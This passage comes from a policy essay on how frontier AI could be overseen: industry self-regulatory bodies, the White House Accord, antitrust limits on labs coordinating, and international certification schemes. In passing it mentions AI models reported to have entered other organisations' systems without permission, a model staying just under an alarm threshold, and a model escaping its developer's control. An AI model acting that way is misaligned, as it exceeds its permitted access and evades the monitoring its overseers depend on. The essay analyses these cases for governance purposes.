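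Google would begin with an easier requirement, that each developer publish its own safety framework and have outside auditors check its compliance every year. Audits of the models themselves would follow once standards existed. This is a sensible order, but the first audits would provide little evidence of whether a model was safe. The chemical industry's certified management systems had the same limitation. Google would also let companies respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, and would send the final report only to the FARO, so outsiders could not judge how strict the auditors had been.

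Secrecy would be harder to manage than at FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset. A body that tested every lab's unreleased models would learn how they could be misused, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If it shared too little with the government, officials might learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could become an extension of them without the usual legal protections. Google's proposal that staff hold security clearances helps with the first of these last two dangers but not the second.

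### Who would supervise

Every plan needs a supervisor that can tell when the SRO is wrong. The SEC, Bessent's reported choice, has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency. But Thomas says it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The companies would also be unfamiliar to the SEC, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time, according to Claims Journal, although both were considering going public.

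Thomas prefers CAISI because it already tests models. He would separate its testing work from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate. The main drawback is that the Commerce Department traditionally promotes American industry. Thomas thinks this matters less than it once did, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies and any supervisor will follow the party in power. He expects the SRO's board to provide the independence instead, because the president could not remove its members.

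An agency's technical skill probably matters more than its experience with SROs. An agency that understands AI can learn how to review another body's rules, but one that doesn't would have to take the SRO's word on whether a test was good enough. Even the SEC missed Madoff's fraud, in a business it knew well.

### The constitutional objection

The private nondelegation doctrine, which already poses legal problems for FINRA, would also apply to an AI body with similar powers. The Cato Institute argues that a supervisor with enough control to satisfy the courts would introduce approvals, appeals and delays, removing the speed that made a private body attractive, while weaker supervision would leave a private body using government power without proper accountability.

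The institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in the subject. One for cyber risks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the common threshold and minimum standards. The private bodies would write and run tests. Either only a government agency could block a model or impose a serious penalty, or a private body's penalty would take effect only after a prompt agency review.

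This would be easier to defend in court and would give each body a more expert supervisor. However, a developer would have to satisfy several bodies before releasing one general-purpose model, and Britain had trouble when it divided financial regulation in this way. It is also unclear which agency would handle a model that escaped its developer's control. The most useful part of the proposal is its separation of testing from punishment, which a single SRO could also adopt.

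Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, makes a more sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. He argues that FINRA violates the Appointments Clause because its staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed by the president or confirmed by the Senate. His organisation made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If he is right, no amount of supervision would make the SRO constitutional unless its leaders became government officers.

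Courts have not settled this question. Thomas's plan is more vulnerable to the argument than it first appears, because he values the board for being outside the president's control, and Morgan thinks that is what makes such a body unlawful. Leaving the severe penalties to the supervisor would help, since its leaders would be properly appointed officials. Even then, an AI developer facing the loss of billions of dollars in sales would have strong reason to take the question to the Supreme Court.

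### How the executive order stalled

Trump's advisers had been divided over AI since the spring. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted stronger safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser, thought regulation would slow American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

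They first fought over a different order. Early drafts would have made developers share their models with the government before release. By 21 May, when the White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony, the order had become voluntary and would have given the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that Trump cancelled the ceremony that day after calls with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. On 2 June he signed a weaker order that asked companies to share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Hassabis's first phase closely resembles this version.

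In August the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials presented the idea to Trump and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August. Trump then called Zuckerberg, who opposed it. One person briefed on the call told Politico that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but wanted the SRO's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach.

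Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke to Trump. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, says the three men worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it. Musk had publicly praised Hassabis's framework in July, so he may have objected less to the general idea than to the details or the companies likely to benefit.

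The three executives had commercial reasons to resist, since Meta and Musk's company would have to obey the new body and Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. But their worry about control was reasonable, because Hassabis had not said how the board would be chosen, and public accounts of Bessent's plan left this out too. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for a similar reason, saying that AI companies' requests for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". A published rule for electing the board, like the one Thomas proposed, might have reduced this opposition somewhat.

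Competition with China also weighed against the plan. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released a model in July that rivalled more expensive American ones, and Zuckerberg argued in August that delaying American models by even a month would risk the country's lead. Hassabis had wanted the body to be working by the end of 2026. An executive order would have been only a partial success because, unlike a statute, it could not have made membership compulsory for every developer.

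### Congress in December 2026

By early December Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states were continuing to write their own. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the resulting dispute over who should regulate. The FINRA model had some support in Congress, including from Republican Senator Dave McCormick, but the main House bills relied on audits and the powers of government departments.

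The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would allow stricter state laws. The federal rules would then be a minimum, and developers would not get the single national rulebook that many of them want.

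The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which was revealed just before the bill's introduction, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

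Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and need to be reintroduced. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain. If Trump vetoed such a bill, Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

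## The AI companies' own standards body and the White House Accord

In September 2026, with Congress undecided and Trump's executive order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body with no public supervisor. Within days of the first reports of the plan, six companies signed an accord with Trump in which each promised to check its own models and hire an outside auditor.

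### What OpenAI confirmed and what unnamed sources added

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times. Most other details of the plan come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, a technology news site.

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. A second report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier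 AI*, gives the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and cautions that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. After the executive order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report.

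李 lists four planned functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and work out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last may be the most useful. Suppose two labs have both promised to test new models for help with biological weapons. One gives a team of virologists three months, and the other asks the model 50 questions. Both have kept their word, and a customer can't easily tell them apart. A common standard could set how much testing the promise requires.

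Incident reports have a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Without a shared definition of an incident, a lab that reports four could be less safe than a lab that reports one, or just more candid.

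The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join SAFA. Meta and many developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models passed a capability threshold that SAFA would set. However, SAFA could not force outsiders to comply, because it would lack a statute like the one that gives FINRA power over people who never joined it.

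The reports do not set out any penalties. The obvious penalty for a private body to use is expulsion, but this would do little harm to a lab unless customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

SAFA's independence will also depend on who runs it. The people under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, so he would have ties to a company that SAFA would assess and to the government's testers. 李 reports that the group had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

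### Why not use the Frontier Model Forum

The same three companies and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and standards. Thomas's first design would have turned the Forum into the industry's SRO. SAFA's planners instead want a separate body with more power to implement standards and perhaps a direct role in testing.

A smaller group may also find it easier to agree. Meta belongs to the Forum, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers that each company take responsibility for its own products. Leaving Meta out would make the rules easier to write but weaken the main argument for them, that they bind every serious rival.

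One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the idea, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry. SAFA could prove that scepticism wrong by publishing a standard that one of its founders then fails to meet.

### What six companies promised Trump

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. It commits each company that develops frontier models to four layers of checks:

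- internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

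The layers are sensible, but each company decides what its own controls should do, and the outside auditor assesses whether they work as the company intended. Suppose a lab sets an alarm to go off only when a model tries to break into another company's network more than 100 times in a day. The auditor could confirm that the alarm works, even though a model could make 90 attempts a day without triggering it. Audits of the chemical industry's management systems had the same limitation. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no technical standards for what auditors must test and does not identify who will do the work.

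SAFA could fill both gaps, but it may open too late for the first audits. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. If SAFA opens in early 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before anyone has set a common qualification for the job.

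### What a company loses by missing a date

The Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certificate that a company could lose. Trump called it "morally binding". The legal part of L in the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L, is therefore zero.

The companies may still meet the dates. Hiring an auditor is cheap for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and failing to hire one after promising the president would be embarrassing. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could also sue a company that misled its customers about its safety checks. But a company faces a more expensive decision if the auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault, but the Accord does not require the company to delay the launch or tell anyone outside.

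The government has other ways to hurt a company that displeases it, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic in June. A signatory might fear similar treatment, so the real L may be above zero. Such measures are a poor substitute for a penalty, though, because no company can tell which failure would provoke them, and the government could just as easily use them against a company that had met every deadline.

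Secrecy makes the checks harder to trust. In August the White House and several AI companies reviewed a framework for evaluating models, but the White House would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). The Accord is public, but each company's audits go to a committee of its own board.

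Earlier voluntary commitments had mixed results. In July 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic made safety commitments to the Biden administration, and others joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes evidence of progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity, but more work remaining on public reporting of models' capabilities. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company might decline to comment even if it intended to keep its commitments, but the commitments did not require it to answer.

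### What competitors may agree on

The companies must also avoid breaking antitrust law when they write standards together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that, under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. For agreements that form part of a legitimate collaboration, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

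An agreement between labs to delay new models looks like a restriction on output, because customers get less than they would have under competition. A shared test is different because each lab can still decide when to release its model. The table shows how courts would probably treat several kinds of agreement, though no court has ruled on any of them in an AI case.

| What the labs agree to do | Likely treatment |
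|---|---|
| Warn one another about a newly discovered weakness | Low risk if they share technical details and not business plans |
| Develop one safety test, with each lab deciding how to use the results | Rule of reason; usually defensible |
| Release no model that fails the test | Rule of reason is likely; the labs would need to show that the test is necessary and doesn't unfairly exclude rivals |
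| Delay every new model by six months | High risk; a court might apply the per se rule |
| Do no more for safety than the standard requires | High risk, because the labs would be agreeing not to improve their products |

Europe has already punished an agreement like the one in the last row. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they collaborated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. A safety standard should therefore be a minimum that members may exceed. Even with an American exemption, the labs would still be subject to European competition law.

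The labs have made their position harder by calling publicly for a slowdown. John Bergmayer, of the campaign group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that they could have emphasised joint safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a consequence. The agreements would differ in practice, because a lab could release a model as soon as it passed a shared test, whereas a six-month delay would hold back even a safe model.

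Amodei's proposals include both kinds. One is a checkpoint where a model with a dangerous skill, such as breaking into software without help, would have to pass safety checks before further development or release. Another is a limit on the computing power that labs use for training. The checkpoint should be easier to defend, because the limit would also hold back harmless models. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support.

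A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, nevertheless thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because they increase output in the long run and any limits they impose are a necessary part of a legitimate project. His argument seems stronger for a delay tied to one test and one danger than for a general slowdown.

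In September a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development and possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim is unproven, and chief executives who publicly agree with an essay have not necessarily made a deal. But the damages could be large, because a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can normally recover three times the loss. If a court found that a slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 30 million people for six months, the loss would be $360 million and the damages $1.08 billion.

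### How the government could protect cooperation

The Justice Department can use a business review letter to tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement on AI would help companies share warnings about weaknesses and perhaps run joint tests. It would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, although a court might find it persuasive.

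General guidance would help too. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that they asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had not yet issued any.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection to companies considering an agreement to slow development, according to Holland & Knight. The Act requires courts to judge a standards organisation under the rule of reason and, if the organisation has notified the government, limits damages to the actual loss. These protections cover the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. The organisation must also have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which three companies writing rules in private would lack.

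The Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested as a temporary basis for an AI body, could protect the companies themselves from antitrust claims, including private ones. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies a legal defence for actions taken within those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Act might suit shared tests for biological weapons, but a president who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to slow down.

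The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's phrase; he suspects the companies want regulation and an exemption to keep rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

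According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust specialists the Chamber asked also opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name them or say how many replied, so their answers illustrate experts' arguments but don't show how widely experts hold them. One specialist warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that a standards organisation could work within existing law. That seems right for SAFA as described in the September reports, since it would mostly write tests and reporting rules. The exemption matters for a coordinated slowdown, and SAFA would be easier to defend if its members kept its standards work separate from the slowdown.

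### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. David Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and the exemption request a pretext for a cartel.

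Gomez competes with these labs, and SAFA as reported is not a cartel in the usual sense. Its planned functions don't include setting prices or dividing customers, and its founders expected to undergo the first assessments themselves. But his question about who writes the rules is a good one. If a SAFA assessment cost $20 million, that would be 0.05% of yearly revenue for a lab with $40 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million. If large customers started to insist on SAFA's approval, the smaller lab could lose them by not joining, even if no law required it to.

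A high capability threshold would spare most small companies, but SAFA's founders would control it and could lower it when a cheaper rival appeared. SAFA could reduce this risk by reserving board seats, as FINRA does, having an independent body hear appeals, and letting any developer use its tests without joining. The September reports describe no such protections, so Gomez's suspicion is reasonable even if "cartel" is the wrong word.

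### Could private standards delay a law?

In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele uses financial crises to argue that self-regulation must not replace a broader set of rules. Libor and the American nuclear regulator's plans for fewer inspections both support his argument. In each case, officials did less because a private body appeared to be doing the work.

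The same could happen with AI. Trump said when he signed the Accord that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the Accord's terms. An official who opposes new laws can now point to six signatures and a timetable. Zuckerberg can welcome the Accord without changing his mind about industry-wide rules, because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

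The companies reply that they can't wait for Congress. In the Accord, they called the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law required them, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. The text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has also called for formal government standards and a regulator. The companies' reply has some merit, because Congress had passed no comprehensive law by December while the labs kept training new models, and a tested private standard would give legislators a better starting point than having none.

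The American securities dealers' voluntary code did not prevent the Maloney Act of 1938, partly because leading investment bankers admitted that voluntary groups needed legal backing. If SAFA's standards are not to prevent legislation either, its members would need to say publicly when those standards have failed, and to keep asking for a supervisor even after they are used to working without one.

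## Proposals for an international AI standards body

SAFA would unite three American companies, and the September reports mention no role for foreign governments. The most detailed design for an intergovernmental body is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check how well each country regulates its AI developers. Seven of the twelve authors worked at universities and two at Microsoft. They left out military AI, where they expected agreement to take longer, and hoped that civilian rules would give governments some practice for military ones.

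### Certifying countries instead of companies

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the EU has a similar rule. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards. Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short.

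The IAIO would certify a country's oversight of AI rather than its companies or their products, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Its main advantage is that it protects developers' secrets. An inspector may need to know how a developer built a frontier model to judge whether it is safe, and a rival country would want the same information. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to learn nuclear secrets. Under their plan, an American regulator would inspect OpenAI, and the IAIO would inspect the regulator. A national regulator can also act faster than an international body, and it already has the legal power to punish a company.

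The drawback is that a government may be lenient with its own national champion. The IAIO would have to detect this without examining the models itself.

### What the auditors would check

The IAIO's auditors would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest judging the regulator by results, as FATF does with its 11 outcomes, so a country with an excellent AI law but too few inspectors to enforce it would fail.

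One proposed standard would require three kinds of licence for a lab in a certified country to train a large model. The lab's own licence would depend on its security and past compliance. To get a licence for the model, the lab would tell the regulator in advance what data and hardware it will use, and either the lab or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers. The data centre would also need a licence, and would have to refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed labs or projects, account for all its advanced chips and report any customer that trains a frontier model. The regulator could then check that the lab used the hardware it named, and could set conditions on the model's release.

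Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations as an example of a threshold, a hundredth of the figure in the American plans of 2026. They expected the number to change as technology improved. The data centre described earlier would reach this threshold in about 28 hours, compared with 116 days for the American one.

Adjusting the licensing threshold sensibly could require a lab's most valuable secrets. Suppose a lab finds a way to achieve the same ability with a tenth of the computing. A model that used to need slightly more than 10^24 operations now needs slightly more than 10^23, so it no longer needs a licence. The IAIO should lower the threshold, but the lab's government may not want to tell it why. The IAEA dealt with a similar problem when governments gave it intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. It restricted the information to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality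 agreements and allowed governments to brief its director general privately. An AI-producing country could also recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, though other countries would then have less reason to agree. Trager and colleagues accept that some governments would still withhold useful information.

Many countries could not afford a regulator of this kind. The IAIO could monitor companies for these countries at their request and leave punishment to them. It could also arrange help from other members. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

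### When joining pays

The IAIO would leave penalties to its members. They would pass laws banning AI products from uncertified countries, including goods that used such AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues that found treaties tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. This finding supports the proposal, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

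An example with three countries shows that whether a country gains by joining can depend on members acting together. X and Y have IAIO certificates and Z does not. Z's companies make $1 billion a year in profit from AI sales to X and another $1 billion from sales to Y. Z also buys its chips from X and Y. Either could supply all it needs, but doing without both would cost it $0.7 billion a year. Regulating its AI industry to the IAIO's standard would cost Z $1.5 billion a year, mostly because its companies would release models later. Z would lose $1 billion a year if only one member cut off trade in AI and chips, which is less than the cost of joining, but $2.7 billion if both did.

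| What X and Y do | Z's yearly loss if it stays out | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|
| X bans Z's AI products; Y does nothing | $1 billion | No |
| X bans Z's products and withholds chips; Y still sells it chips | $1 billion | No |
| X bans Z's products; both withhold chips | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| Both ban Z's products but still sell it chips | $2 billion | Yes |
| Both ban Z's products and withhold chips | $2.7 billion | Yes |

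In the second row, X's chip controls achieve nothing because Y sells Z the chips instead. Countries that control exports of missile and weapons technology try to prevent this with a "no undercut" policy, under which one member doesn't make a sale that another has refused.

Y might also prefer to let X alone ban imports from Z. If Z's cheap models would save businesses in Y $0.2 billion a year, Y loses that amount by banning them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If Y lifted its ban, it would lose its own certificate and its companies could no longer sell AI to X. Y would keep the ban as long as those sales were worth more than $0.2 billion a year.

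This makes the arrangement stronger while every member stays, but more likely to collapse if one leaves. If X left the IAIO, Z would have only Y's $1 billion market to lose by leaving, and might leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow in this way.

The example also assumes that X and Y can recognise an AI product from Z, which is much harder than recognising an airliner from Z. If Z could disguise half its sales, the two import bans would cost it only $1 billion, and without chip controls it would stay out.

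### What has changed since 2023

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have their own regulators, and thought that licensing and liability rules would probably emerge in the coming years. In December 2026 the United States still had no federal licensing system for frontier models, so the IAIO could not have certified the country.

That puts the United States in Z's position, but with far more bargaining power. Members would have to ban OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products that their own businesses use every day. A ban on chip exports would make no sense, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. FATF faces a milder version of this problem and has never put a G7 country on its grey list. Trager's design could work well on a medium-sized country that depends on foreign customers, but most frontier developers are in two very large countries.

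Later proposals each include part of the design. In September 2026 a group of governments called for an international institution to set standards and verify that countries or companies meet them, but did not mention trade penalties. In October Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed using market access as pressure without waiting for a new organisation.

### A FATF for AI

The simplest alternative would copy FATF's mutual evaluations and its lists. Experts from several countries would assess how another country supervised its AI developers, publish their findings and list the country if it did badly. Members would not have to ban anything. FATF's grey list costs countries money largely because foreign banks become wary of them, and an AI list would be meant to cause a similar reaction among companies.

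This plan leaves out the role of banks. Their closest equivalents in AI are companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, which every frontier developer needs. A cloud company might check customers from a listed country more carefully, or turn them away, if its own government could fine it for helping an unlicensed developer. Banks already faced fines of this kind, but governments would first have to create them for AI.

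A FATF for AI would be quick to set up, because it could start with as few countries as FATF did. But its lists would probably hurt countries that rent computing power from abroad and have little effect on countries that have their own.

### Google's reciprocity

Google wants other governments to sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that a model its proposed FARO had verified would automatically count as verified abroad. This is a form of mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's tests or approvals. Google describes only the American side of the arrangement, but presumably other countries' regulators would test their own companies' models and the United States would accept the results.

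If countries recognised each other's test results, they would avoid a lot of repeated work. A lab that sells in 30 countries would otherwise face up to 30 sets of tests, each of which could reveal how to misuse the model. Countries with few experts could also rely on tests done by countries with more.

The body in Google's plan is modelled on FINRA. Its arrangement with other countries is closer to the SEC's acceptance of IFRS accounts from foreign companies, which works because the IASB has written a single set of rules. Google's plan has no common rulebook, so countries could recognise one another's approvals while testing for different things. If one regulator's tests are much easier to pass and either approval gives access to the same markets, developers have a reason to move to that regulator's country, and the stricter regulator has a reason to relax its own tests.

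The electrical industry has one way to prevent this. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission runs peer reviews among the bodies that test products, and in return countries may not repeat the tests. Google could add such a review to its plan, but this would be a big step for the United States because foreign experts would assess the FARO.

### A body that starts in America

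Hassabis proposes beginning with an American Standards Body and letting other countries build on its work. He says it could cover frontier models from any country, including open-weight ones. Once a pass became compulsory, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot would need one to release its best model in the United States. He hopes the American effort will then help other countries reach a consensus on the most serious risks.

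Rules from a large market sometimes spread. Trager and colleagues describe how the EU's privacy law influenced companies' policies and the laws of at least 120 countries. The first Basel accord similarly grew out of an agreement between the United States and Britain. Hassabis's plan combines FINRA's structure with this way of spreading a standard, but leaves out the Basel Committee's consensus process, which lets members such as Germany and Japan argue over the rules before applying them. He proposes no foreign members for the board of his Standards Body.

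An American body would have the great advantage of being close to most of the companies it tested, but it would also be exposed to American politics. The executive order for a similar body stalled after Trump spoke to Zuckerberg, and a country that had adopted that body's rules would have had no say.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues also proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. Trager and colleagues object that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and highly political. The United States and China can each veto action there. The nuclear powers also had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI countries are competing with each other.

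### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. Reports differ on how many countries signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the European Commission. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the Commission because two of them are Finnish.

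The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI reached certain levels of ability.

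In the first request, the leaders did not ask one another to pass laws requiring companies to test their models. Companies can promise to run the tests, but only governments can make them mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the levels of ability that would trigger a meeting.

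Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb told POLITICO that he personally wanted a UN body like the IAEA, but he left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hoped the United States and China would eventually join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause in AI development. These choices made the statement easier to sign, and more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by the end of October.

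Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the governments' focus on a global agreement, which he said would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that governments can enforce their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But hacking laws apply after the damage is done, and the leaders also wanted tests to prevent it.

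### The Paris call

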